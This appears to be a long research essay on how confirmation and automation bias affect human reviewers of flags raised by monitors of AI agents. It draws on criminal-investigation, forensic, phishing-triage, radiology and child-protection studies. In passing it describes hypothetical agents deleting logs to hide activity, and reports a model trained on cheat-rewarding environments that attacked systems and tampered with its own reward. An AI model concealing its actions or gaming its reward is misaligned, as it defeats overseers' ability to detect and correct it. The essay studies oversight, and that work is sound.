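In *A Recipe for Bias*, O'Brien (2009) had people read a mock police file on a murder to measure how they search for evidence. The early pages pointed to a man called Briggs, whom the victim had fired and who had no alibi. Later pages reported an unregistered gun in his apartment, but they also weakened the case against him. The shooting had probably happened an hour later than police first thought, and the victim's nephew had a gambling problem and stood to inherit half a fortune.

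Participants then chose three lines of inquiry from a list of 25, eight of which concerned Briggs. They chose four further reports from a list of eight, three of which were about Briggs. O'Brien also tested what they remembered and how they interpreted ambiguous facts, such as an ounce of cocaine in the victim's bedroom.

O'Brien ran this experiment twice, with 123 students and then with 96 paid volunteers. Both times, participants who expected other people to judge how persuasively they argued their case proposed more lines of inquiry about Briggs than a control group with no such task. In the first experiment, they also read the ambiguous evidence as more consistent with his guilt. Telling people that they would be judged on their methods, or on finding the right answer, made no detectable difference, though O'Brien cautions that those instructions may not have made anyone feel accountable.

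A related experiment, which O'Brien published the same year as *Prime Suspect*, tested the effect of naming a suspect early. Some students had to say, halfway through a police file, who they thought the murderer was. According to *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a blog post about the research, nearly all named the obvious man, and they still tended to suspect him after a stronger suspect had emerged. Students who named someone early showed more bias towards that person's guilt than students who did not.

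O'Brien also tried two remedies. Students who had to explain how their suspect might be innocent ended up no more biased than those who had named nobody, but those who had to name two more suspects stayed as biased as before. Listing other suspects may do little to weaken the case against the first one, whereas arguing for innocence requires addressing that case directly. For the log files, this would mean that adding "automatic purge" to a list of explanations helps less than asking what would show that the agent was not hiding anything, because that question leads to the disk record.

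Lenz and colleagues tested a similar idea on 293 serving and trainee police officers in Germany, using the Schiedam case with the names changed. Some officers had to name a likely suspect, and others had to reconstruct two possible versions of events. All then received evidence that made Kees B's guilt very unlikely. Some had to list how it supported their earlier answer, and others how it contradicted that answer. Officers who reconstructed events proposed more steps aimed at the evidence in general, and those who looked for contradictions proposed more steps that would test their assumptions. But every group rated Kees B's guilt between 42 and 45 out of 100 on average.

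The instructions may have been too brief to change anyone's mind about guilt. There may also have been little bias to remove, because people in a pilot study did not rate Kees B as significantly more likely to be guilty than some unknown person. The effect on the proposed steps is also fragile, because it mostly disappeared when Lenz and colleagues analysed only the officers who had followed both instructions, and two people coding the same steps often disagreed. A remedy could still improve a reviewer's search without immediately changing their verdict, so experimenters should measure both.

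The seriousness of an accusation may also affect how people search for evidence. *Let's find the evidence* (2010) reports that law students' preference for incriminating lines of inquiry grew with the severity of the crime, but O'Brien found no such effect in one experiment. If the effect is real, reviewers would search most one-sidedly in the cases a monitor puts in its highest harm tier.

### Reading ambiguous evidence

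Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same record. Ask and Granhag (2005), in *Motivational sources of confirmation bias in criminal investigations*, gave 50 criminal investigators and 68 students facts from a homicide inquiry. Some first read that the prime suspect had jealousy as a motive, and others read that someone else might have committed the crime. Everyone then read the same evidence, including a locked door that the suspect could have locked either to keep the killer from coming back or because she was the killer.

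The students interpreted the evidence in line with the background they had been given, and considered the prime suspect guilty only when they knew of a motive. The investigators considered her guilty either way. This suggests that the investigators were less open to an innocent explanation, even when the file offered one, but the experiment did not show that a new hypothesis swayed them.

Experience could explain this. If most prime suspects in the investigators' past cases were guilty, it was partly reasonable for them to presume guilt. Reviewers of AI agents may learn to presume innocence, because most of the flags they see could be false. An experienced reviewer might read every ambiguous log as harmless, regardless of the triage summary, and that habit would be just as hard to correct with evidence.

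Ambiguous evidence can also strengthen a belief in guilt as it accumulates. Charman, Kavetski and Mueller (2017) showed police officers an initial piece of DNA or eyewitness evidence that incriminated a suspect, cleared the suspect or did neither. The officers then evaluated four ambiguous items: an alibi, a composite sketch, a handwriting comparison and an informant's tip. Their initial belief predicted how they interpreted these items, and their interpretation predicted their final belief. But even officers who first saw evidence of innocence became more convinced of guilt as they evaluated the items.

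Several small misreadings can produce a large error. Suppose a flagged session has an 8% chance of being a real problem, and a reviewer finds four ambiguous log entries that are equally likely in good and bad sessions. The reviewer's estimate should therefore stay at 8%. If the reviewer instead treats each entry as one and a half times as likely in a bad session, the odds rise about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1) and the estimate rises to about 31%. The reviewer may then feel that four separate entries support the flag.

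Forensic scientists have found similar effects when experts compare physical traces. Dror and Charlton (2006) gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had judged years earlier in real cases. The researchers added case information that should not affect whether two prints match, such as a suspect's confession or verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments.

That figure comes from only six examiners, who changed four of 24 judgments. They also changed two of another 24 judgments made without any case information, so bias doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. The difference of two judgments could easily be chance. The experiment shows that experts sometimes contradict themselves, but it can't establish how often case information causes this.

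Later research makes the general effect more credible. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an experiment in which DNA analysts interpreted the same mixture differently if they knew one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. It also cites similar findings in many other fields, including digital forensics, the closest of them to reading an agent's log. The effect is strongest when the evidence is hard to judge, as with distorted bite marks or inconclusive polygraph charts.

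Some labels that cast suspicion have no such effect. *Justice at Risk?* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 368 Belgian students, 236 Dutch students and 75 Belgians eligible for jury service. Participants read about an assault with inconclusive evidence and a defendant who denied it. Some also read an expert's assessment that the defendant had a high or low risk of reoffending. The assessment had no detectable effect on verdicts or on how participants evaluated the evidence. But participants who read that the risk was low found the defendant's denial more credible than those who read that it was high or saw no assessment.

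A reoffending assessment predicts future behaviour, so participants could sensibly set it aside when judging a past assault. A suspicion flag is about the act under review, so it is harder to ignore and the reviewer has better reason to use it. The finding about low risk is a reason to test all-clears as well as flags, since a reassuring label may make an agent's explanation more believable.

### Doubting the evidence that clears a suspect

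People also examine unwelcome evidence more critically. In a doctoral thesis, Ask (2006) describes an experiment in which 49 criminal investigators rated a witness who either supported or contradicted the main hypothesis in a homicide case. They judged the contradicting witness's statement less reliable, although the witness's background and viewing conditions were the same in both versions. In a later experiment by Ask and colleagues, police trainees drew opposite conclusions from the same detail. When a witness had stood ten metres away, some wrote that the distance made the identification unreliable, while others wrote that anyone ought to see what a person looks like from ten metres.

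Some of this doubt is justified. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the agent was hiding something, and the only other possibility is an automatic purge. A disk record that is right 80% of the time then indicates a purge:

odds of concealment = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.25

The chance that the agent was hiding something falls to 69%. If it was, the record is wrong, so the chance that the record is wrong is also 69%. The reviewer would be right to call the record probably mistaken and to trust it less than one that matched their view.

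The error is to stay at 90%. If a second, independent record of the same quality also indicated a purge, the chance of concealment should drop to 36%. A reviewer who dismisses each record as "probably mistaken" will never lower their estimate, however many such records they see. Ask's experiment does not distinguish justified doubt from this kind of dismissal, because the investigators rated reliability and nobody calculated how far their belief in guilt should have moved.

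People discount some types of evidence more easily than others. Ask, Rebelius and Granhag (2008) found that whether evidence suited police trainees' hypothesis affected their ratings of DNA evidence less than their ratings of photographs or witnesses. A timestamp in a log is probably more like DNA, and an agent's explanation of its own behaviour more like a witness statement. A suspicious reviewer could dismiss an agent's claim that "the user asked me to tidy up" as a lie, but would find it harder to dismiss the user's request in the prompt.

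Time pressure seems to make this bias worse. In another experiment, Ask and Granhag found that hurried officers stuck more closely to their initial beliefs and responded less to the evidence. Reviewers who spend a few minutes on each case may do the same.

### The fingerprint from Madrid

In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the terrorist bombings of commuter trains in Madrid. *The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) uses the case as its leading example of how expectations affect forensic work. The case began with a computer search. According to the FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* (2004), Spanish authorities sent digital images of partial fingerprints from plastic bags that had contained detonator caps, and the FBI ran them through its automated identification system. The system returned a list of 20 candidates, with Mayfield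 in fourth place.

An FBI examiner compared the prints and declared a match, and a second examiner and a unit chief agreed. The main investigation of the error, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), found that the primary cause was the unusual similarity of the prints. But the examiners also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print after finding real points of similarity, and began to see further features in the blurred Madrid print that were clear only in his.

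The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match, so this check was not independent. *Biased and Biasing* calls this a bias cascade, in which one person's hypothesis passes to the next person and affects how they read the evidence. O'Brien describes the same problem among Dutch crime analysts whose job is to give police a fresh view of a case. Analysts who knew the investigating team's theory were more likely to reach a similar one.

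In April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory defended its match instead of properly re-examining the print. By then, investigators had also learned that Mayfield had converted to Islam and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The examiners had not known this when they first declared the match, but the Office of the Inspector General thought it probably contributed to their failure to reconsider. Spain eventually matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised to Mayfield, who had spent two weeks in custody.

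| Step | Where the suspicion came from |
|---|---|
| The system lists Mayfield among 20 candidates | Machine |
| The first examiner reads features of Mayfield's print into the Madrid print | A machine's candidate and a human's reading |
| A second examiner and a unit chief confirm the match | Human, since both knew the first result |
| The laboratory stands by the match after Spain's report | Human |
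| Mayfield's religion and legal work add to the suspicion | Human |

Mayfield ranked fourth on the system's list, so the examiners did not simply accept its top choice. But the system still contributed to the misidentification. It searched the prints of tens of millions of people for the ones most like the Madrid print, and a search that large is likely to find an innocent person with a very similar print. The similarity had already put Mayfield on the list, so treating it as fresh evidence meant counting it twice. A monitor that searches millions of sessions for signs of concealment will also find harmless sessions that closely resemble concealment.

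People made most of the later mistakes, and could just as easily have made them after a tip from an informant. The case is therefore better evidence of how people defend a suspicion than of how much they trust a machine.

### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

Face recognition has produced similar errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy photograph of a partly hidden, hooded face. Police had no corroborating evidence. Police in another case held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

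In Woodruff's case, police seem to have given contrary evidence too little weight, but it is unclear from the bare facts whether officers watched the footage and discounted it or never checked it against her. In some other cases, police made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm the software's match. Even without such remarks, a witness's agreement can be weak support for a match. The software selects people who look like the offender, so a witness may pick out an innocent lookalike for the same reason.

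The nine wrongful arrests can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows the total number of arrests made using face recognition, and the nine are only the cases that somebody discovered and publicised. The count probably misses innocent people who pleaded guilty or never learned that police had used the software. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years they used it, but nine is a national count and can't be divided by one city's total. The count also doesn't show whether police would have arrested fewer innocent people by relying on eyewitnesses, or how many of the nine arrests a careful officer would have prevented.

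### Detectives and log reviewers

Detectives may be more biased than people who review AI agents. They have a human suspect, often face a grieving family and public pressure to solve the crime, and can advance their careers with a conviction. A log reviewer may have only a queue of logs, and loses little by deciding that an agent was tidying up.

O'Brien's experiments suggest that people can show this bias even when their careers are not at stake. The participants were students and paid volunteers who stood to gain only course credit or a small prize, yet expecting to persuade other people was enough to make them favour the obvious suspect's guilt. In the second experiment, this happened even though they had not had to name a suspect. A reviewer who must write a report convincing engineers to shut down an agent is in a similar position. One who only clicks "real problem" or "false alarm"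 has less reason to build a case, although a flag may still narrow what they look for.

Reviewers also usually have nobody arguing against them on a flagged agent's behalf, whereas a defence lawyer can challenge a detective's evidence in court. This removes a check on mistaken suspicions, but also some of the pressure on reviewers to defend them. The agent's owner or developer might object, particularly if the company restricts the agent, but perhaps only after the reviewer has decided.

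The amount of evidence matters more than any of this. Detectives may work on one case for months, with many chances to choose a witness, interpret an alibi or dismiss a contradiction. Reviewers spend a few minutes on most flagged sessions, so they may decide before these later errors can develop. The findings from criminal investigation should apply best to the few cases that reviewers escalate. In those cases, a team may spend days searching logs with "possible attempt to hide activity" at the top of the file, and each new investigator may see both the flag and a colleague's agreement with it.

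## What reviewers do with unflagged activity and with flags they doubt

In the example of the million sessions, about 998,900 sessions receive no flag, and about 1,000 of the 1,090 flags are false. The company therefore needs reviewers who dismiss most flags but keep the correct ones, and who remember that a few unflagged sessions are also bad. A reviewer who is never misled by a false "possible attempt to hide activity" flag might still overlook the copied password file because it raised no flag, or dismiss a correct flag because the previous thirty were wrong.

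### A phishing trial with planted errors

Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts the emails employees report as phishing (messages meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money). In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested how 167 professional security analysts from outside the company worked with it. A control group of 52 sorted 25 emails each, in random order and without help. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on every email with a short written explanation, and their queue began with the emails it had marked malicious. The other 59 got their queue in the same order but didn't know an agent had arranged it.

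The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft staff had reported. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue: one harmless email marked malicious and one malicious email marked harmless. The malicious emails marked harmless came with plausible explanations. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine one.

| The agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Control group's verdicts that matched it |
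|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, the share of analysts who missed it nearly tripled. Its wrong "malicious" verdicts had no detectable effect. Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber stamp" the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and reports that those who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group.

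The result for false flags is imprecise because each analyst saw only one. The true effect could be anything from a decrease of about 13 percentage points to an increase of about 24, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one that "same person" labels had on face matching. For false all-clears, the range is about 12 to 46 points, so there is little doubt that analysts missed more. It is less certain that all-clears mislead people more than flags do, because the two effects differ by about 24 points, with a margin of error of about 25.

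The table also gives little sign that analysts scrutinised the flags well. Careful scrutiny should have led them to confirm more true flags and fewer false ones. Instead, both figures were about six points higher than in the control group, and neither difference was statistically significant. The analysts may have given the flags little weight.

Some of the analysts' trust in the all-clears was justified. Bono had told them that about 95% of the agent's all-clears and 80% of its malicious verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues. Analysts earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. On the 20 emails that the agent cleared, the percentages in the table imply an average of about 18.5 points for analysts who saw the verdicts and 15.7 for the control group. An analyst who accepted every all-clear without opening an email would have earned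 19.

The control group would have done better on those 20 emails if catching a malicious email had been worth more than about 14 points. A company might well consider a missed case of concealment 100 times as bad as a false accusation. But its all-clears may be far more reliable than the agent's. In the million sessions, only about 1 unflagged session in 100,000 is bad, so even with that weighting a reviewer would be right to accept nearly all of them.

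The order of the queue may also explain some of the misses. For analysts who saw the verdicts, the false all-clear was always among the last 20 emails, and the other 19 were harmless. In the control group, the same email could appear anywhere. A long run of harmless emails could make anyone less alert, even without verdicts. The group with the sorted queue and no verdicts could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report how many analysts in that group missed the email.

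Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial supports the way Microsoft's product operates. The product closes every email the agent clears without showing it to an analyst. Bono argues that showing analysts these emails has little benefit because they usually agree with the agent. However, analysts who saw the verdicts caught 54% of the planted false all-clears, and the product would have closed all of those emails. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, analysts who read only the flagged ones would find 70% of the malicious emails in the queue. The control group read every email and found 79%, although the difference was not statistically significant after Bono adjusted for experience.

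### Why an assurance may get less scrutiny

Radiologists also miss more cancers when software doesn't flag them. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with mammograms on which detection software had missed the cancer. Of the readers without the software, 46% said cancer was present, compared with 21% of those using it.

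Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists worked first without help, then with results they believed came from AI programs. The researchers had actually chosen those results and made 12 of them wrong. When the supposed AI result for a cancer was "normal", the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% to between 21% and 33%, depending on how the researchers presented the result. When the result for a healthy lung was "abnormal", unnecessary follow-up rose from 51% to between 80% and 86%.

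False flags and false all-clears therefore both misled these radiologists, whereas only false all-clears detectably affected the phishing analysts. The experiment was small, with five radiologists in the analysis and four false all-clears, which gave 20 readings per condition. The healthy lungs with false flags were also hard cases, since the radiologists wrongly recommended follow-up for half of them even without help. The radiologists had little to check a flag against, with one frontal image and no medical history, while the phishing analysts could look at the email's links, its attachments and screenshots of the pages it led to.

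Reviewers may be more likely to check for themselves after a flag than after an all-clear. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on language models that look for security flaws in code. They gave 11 model configurations from four vendors short pieces of code, some with a known flaw and some with that flaw repaired, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were fabricated. False assurances cited a line of code as a safety check when it did something else, and false alarms claimed that an existing check was missing.

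False assurances reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and for one model raised it from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. That model disputed 80% of false alarms in its answers but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could recognise most false assurances but usually hadn't checked them, much as Skitka's students had not looked at their gauges.

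The pattern held on average across seven more models, though one that flagged nearly everything followed neither kind of false note. Liu and Gao suggest that a reader starts searching when told that something is missing and stops when told that it is present, but they did not test this directly. An assurance that something is present can also be harder to refute, because the reader has to establish that it is absent.

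These results are about language models and don't show how people behave, but they matter for reviewers because companies use language models to filter flags before a person sees them. If the first summary of the log-file case wrongly states that the user asked for a cleanup, a second model might accept this and discard the flag. But if the summary wrongly states that nobody asked for one, the second model might search the prompt and find the request.

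### Dangerous commands without a warning

Sometimes a person has to judge an action without a machine verdict. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt.

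Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline could reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

These prompts carried no warning, and those for dangerous commands looked like those for routine ones, so the test measures vigilance rather than how people respond to flags. It does suggest that a company gets little protection from asking people to approve a long series of mostly harmless actions. The phishing trial's control group also had no machine verdicts, yet caught 79% of the malicious emails. But their whole task was to find malicious emails, and one email in five was malicious, whereas the testers were trying to write code and each met only one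 dangerous command.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the test when it made the automated checker the default. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, who work on their own code. In normal use, people approve 97% of these prompts, but that alone proves little because most commands are safe. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when a request gives them something substantial to judge. A reviewer clicking through unflagged actions one at a time would seldom see such a request.

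### Flags that cry wolf

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to an alarm that has often been false. This is partly reasonable. If 8% of a monitor's flags are right, a reviewer should expect the next one to be false. But it is a mistake to close that flag unread, or to trust it even less than the monitor's record justifies.

Reviewers may have trouble learning that record. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct, and a reviewer who has read 100 flags will have about a 40% chance of never having seen a real problem. Wrong dismissals also distort the record. If reviewers of the original monitor dismiss a third of its 90 true flags, the company will count 60 correct flags out of 1,090, or 5.5% instead of 8%. Reviewers who learn of this figure will have even less reason to read the next flag carefully. The company won't discover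 the mistake unless it rechecks some dismissed flags or plants cases with known answers.

Liu and Gao cite research in which false alarms are a main reason software developers ignore or abandon tools that scan code for faults. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes similar findings from experiments on other kinds of advice, in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and giving people some control over the algorithm's output can reduce it.

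Anthropic has reported that its reviewers in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives. The flags concerned training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. A flawed environment may reward cheating, or set a task that the model can complete only by cheating. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the monitors flagged. Because of the wrong dismissals, flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

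Wrongly dismissing environments that allow cheating could have serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments, and in simulations the model attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. These environments were more concentrated than in normal training, so the experiment doesn't show how the wrongly dismissed ones affected Anthropic's real models.

Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, or why. Frequent false alarms are one possible cause, and the company says it wants to make its monitors more precise. But the reviewers also had a growing backlog, and some flaws may have been hard to see. Real problems were much more common here than in the million sessions. During a freeze that began in April and lasted about a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.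 A reviewer who presumed that flags were false would therefore have dismissed many more real problems than one who did the same with agent sessions.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers should then dismiss fewer correct flags, but they will also keep more false ones open unless they get better at telling the two apart.

### Child-protection scores

People who disagree with a score may be using it well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on public records about the family. The highest-risk cases also carry a "mandatory" label, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. A software fault, discovered later, corrupted some of the data behind the scores, often by replacing real values with zeros.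 De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study 11,802 reports in which the displayed score was sometimes wrong.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that displayed the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. Among cases that displayed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the families they visited in that range, investigators found that more than half of the underrated ones needed services, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too low seem to have misled these workers much less than false all-clears misled the phishing analysts.

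The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They heard the caller's account and could read the correct records, so their decisions would have tracked the correct scores better than the displayed ones even if they had never looked at the tool. But they didn't ignore it completely. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The 57% figure for mistaken labels is higher than the overall rate of about 45%, but it is also hard to interpret because many of those cases may have looked worrying without a label.

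In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. The teams that decided which reports to investigate could see a risk score for about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random. Over the following months, those children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the rest. That estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), but a broader index of harm also fell (p = 0.046).

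The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more children with high scores. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that access to the tool slightly weakened the link between a high score and an investigation. They traced that result to 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow groups that never consulted the tool, and removed those children from the analysis.

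The scores seem to have helped by changing what the teams discussed. Teams with access to them wrote more about who had custody, whether there were other children, and what had changed since earlier reports. The workers knew that the tool summarised a family's history but did not use the new allegation, so they could rely on the score for the history and spend their time on information it lacked. If the researchers had measured only how often teams followed high scores, they would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

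A reviewer could use a monitor's score in the same way if they knew which records the monitor was given. If they knew it was given the deletion command but not the user's prompt, they could check the prompt first. This is harder with a typical flag because it comes with a verdict, and reviewers may not know which records the verdict is based on.

Interviews with officials who use such tools fit this evidence. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow found that officials most often combined a tool's output with their own judgment, sometimes ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. But people may not notice when they defer, so interviews could understate how often they do.

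### Accepting the flags that fit

Whether reviewers doubt a flag may also depend on who is flagged. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In experiments testing this, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They showed no general bias towards the prediction, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect did not appear in a later version with Dutch civil servants, conducted soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

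De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Albright on real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool made racial disparities worse.

Low scores can make reviewers less vigilant, but the Colorado trial suggests they can also correct prejudice. Without scores, teams investigated Black children with below-median risk about 60 percentage points more often than other children at similar risk, but the rates were similar when teams had scores. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

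Reviewers of AI agents may favour some agents over others, even though they have no ethnic stereotype to apply to a log. A reviewer who uses a particular coding agent every day might explain away a flag that it deleted logs, but believe the same flag about an unfamiliar agent. An experimenter could test this by changing only the agent's name in the flagged case.

### When people trust an all-clear or dismiss a flag

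People seem less likely to be misled by a machine's all-clear when they have information the machine lacked. The Allegheny workers had both the call and the original records, and false low scores did little to stop them from investigating. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and that people hired later might depend on it more. But access alone isn't enough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had the full text of the dangerous command and missed it because they had no particular reason to read it closely.

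People dismiss flags more readily when doing so brings them no extra work or risk. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the mandatory label. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not be kept. Radiologists followed 86.0% of the false flags when told the result would be kept, compared with 80.5% when told it would not. They also missed more of the cancers that the AI had called normal (33.0% against 26.7%), but that difference could be due to chance. A permanent record of every dismissed flag may therefore counteract the cry-wolf effect but lead to more false accusations.

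Whether reviewers trust flags too much or too little may also depend on the kind of question they face. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where there is already a truth to discover, and algorithm aversion in prediction tasks, such as whether a defendant will be rearrested, where any forecast will sometimes be wrong. Reviewing the deleted log files is diagnostic, because the files disappeared for a reason that reviewers may find in the records. On this view, overtrust should be the greater danger. But developers who ignore code scanners are also doing diagnostic work, so frequent false alarms can apparently produce distrust in either kind of task.

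A long queue could lead a reviewer both to trust all-clears too readily and to dismiss flags too readily. Either choice lets the reviewer move on to the next case, while confirming a flag means writing a report and perhaps stopping an agent. Laboratory evidence on warnings suggests that false alarms should weaken people's trust in a monitor's all-clears as well as in its flags. Neither the phishing trial nor the child-protection studies tested whether this still holds when reviewers would have to read thousands of extra sessions to check unflagged activity.

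## What structured analytic techniques do and whether they work

Intelligence analysts face many of the same problems as reviewers of flagged activity. Their records are incomplete, somebody may be trying to deceive them, and they often begin with a theory suggested by a source or colleague. Intelligence agencies have responded with structured analytic techniques, which are fixed written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst scores how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. A reviewer who used ACH on the deleted log files would have to consider "possible attempt to hide activity" alongside the four other explanations.

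### Why agencies adopted the techniques

Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for CIA analysts working on particularly hard problems. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he argues that analysts need a written procedure because most people cannot check every fact against several explanations in their heads, so they tend to look for support for the explanation that seems most likely.

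Some of the CIA's managers were also unhappy with its reasoning. According to the introduction to Heuer's book, Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's analysis from 1993 to 1996, spent weekends reading papers it had already published. He concluded that about a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their judgments and another third had a flawed one.

The techniques remained largely optional until the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which official reviews attributed partly to intelligence failures. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that a US law made structured techniques mandatory in 2004, and that Britain and other Western countries introduced similar reforms. Agencies adopted most of the techniques because they seemed sensible, with little testing. A 2009 US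 government manual described analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as "highly effective" for large amounts of data but cited no evidence.

### The eight steps of ACH

Heuer sets out the procedure as follows.

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with a group of people who have different perspectives.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including your own assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
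3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
4. Reword, add or merge explanations where necessary, and set aside evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Work down the columns and rank the explanations by how much evidence counts against them.
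6. Ask how the ranking would change if a few crucial items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the ones you think are wrong.
8. Say in advance what new evidence would change your mind.

Heuer considers the third step perhaps the most important, because it counters the habit of testing one explanation at a time. Going through the matrix row by row makes it easier to see which evidence helps distinguish between the explanations and which fits them all.

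Heuer also warns against dropping an explanation just because nobody has found evidence for it. A competent deceiver leaves few traces, so an analyst should keep considering deception until a systematic search has failed to support it. In 1998, US intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have asked whether they could expect to see any sign of a test if India were hiding it.

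This advice would stop a reviewer from clearing an agent just because its log contains no admission of wrongdoing. But most flags may be false, in which case a reviewer who didn't rule out concealment until after a systematic search would spend a lot of time on harmless cases.

### The log files in a matrix

Suppose a reviewer has four pieces of evidence about the deleted logs. The agent deleted them minutes after its repair failed a software test, it had been instructed to "clean up" when it finished, backups of the logs remain, and its notes mention a full disk. In the matrix below, a plus means consistent, a minus means inconsistent and a zero means neither. The percentages are invented estimates of how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true.

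| Evidence | Concealment | Requested cleanup | Automatic purge | Planned exercise | Monitor misread the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion followed a failed test | + (60%) | − (20%) | 0 (40%) | 0 (40%) | 0 (40%) |
| Task said "clean up" | 0 (20%) | + (100%) | 0 (20%) | 0 (20%) | 0 (20%) |
| Backups remain | − (30%) | + (90%) | + (90%) | + (90%) | + (90%) |
| Notes mention a full disk | 0 (10%) | + (30%) | + (60%) | 0 (10%) | 0 (10%) |
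| **Number of minuses** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bayesian probability** | 3% | 47% | 38% | 6% | 6% |

The surviving backups are the most diagnostic evidence on whether the agent was hiding something. An agent that wanted to destroy a record would probably delete the copies too, so the backups are only a third as likely to survive under concealment as under any other explanation. The failed test is less incriminating than it looks, because although it gives the agent a motive, it is only one and a half times as likely under concealment as under a purge.

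ACH ranks explanations by their minuses, and three explanations here tie for first with none. The explanation that the agent was doing the requested cleanup ties for last with concealment, because the user wanted the cleanup at the end and the agent deleted the files right after a failure.

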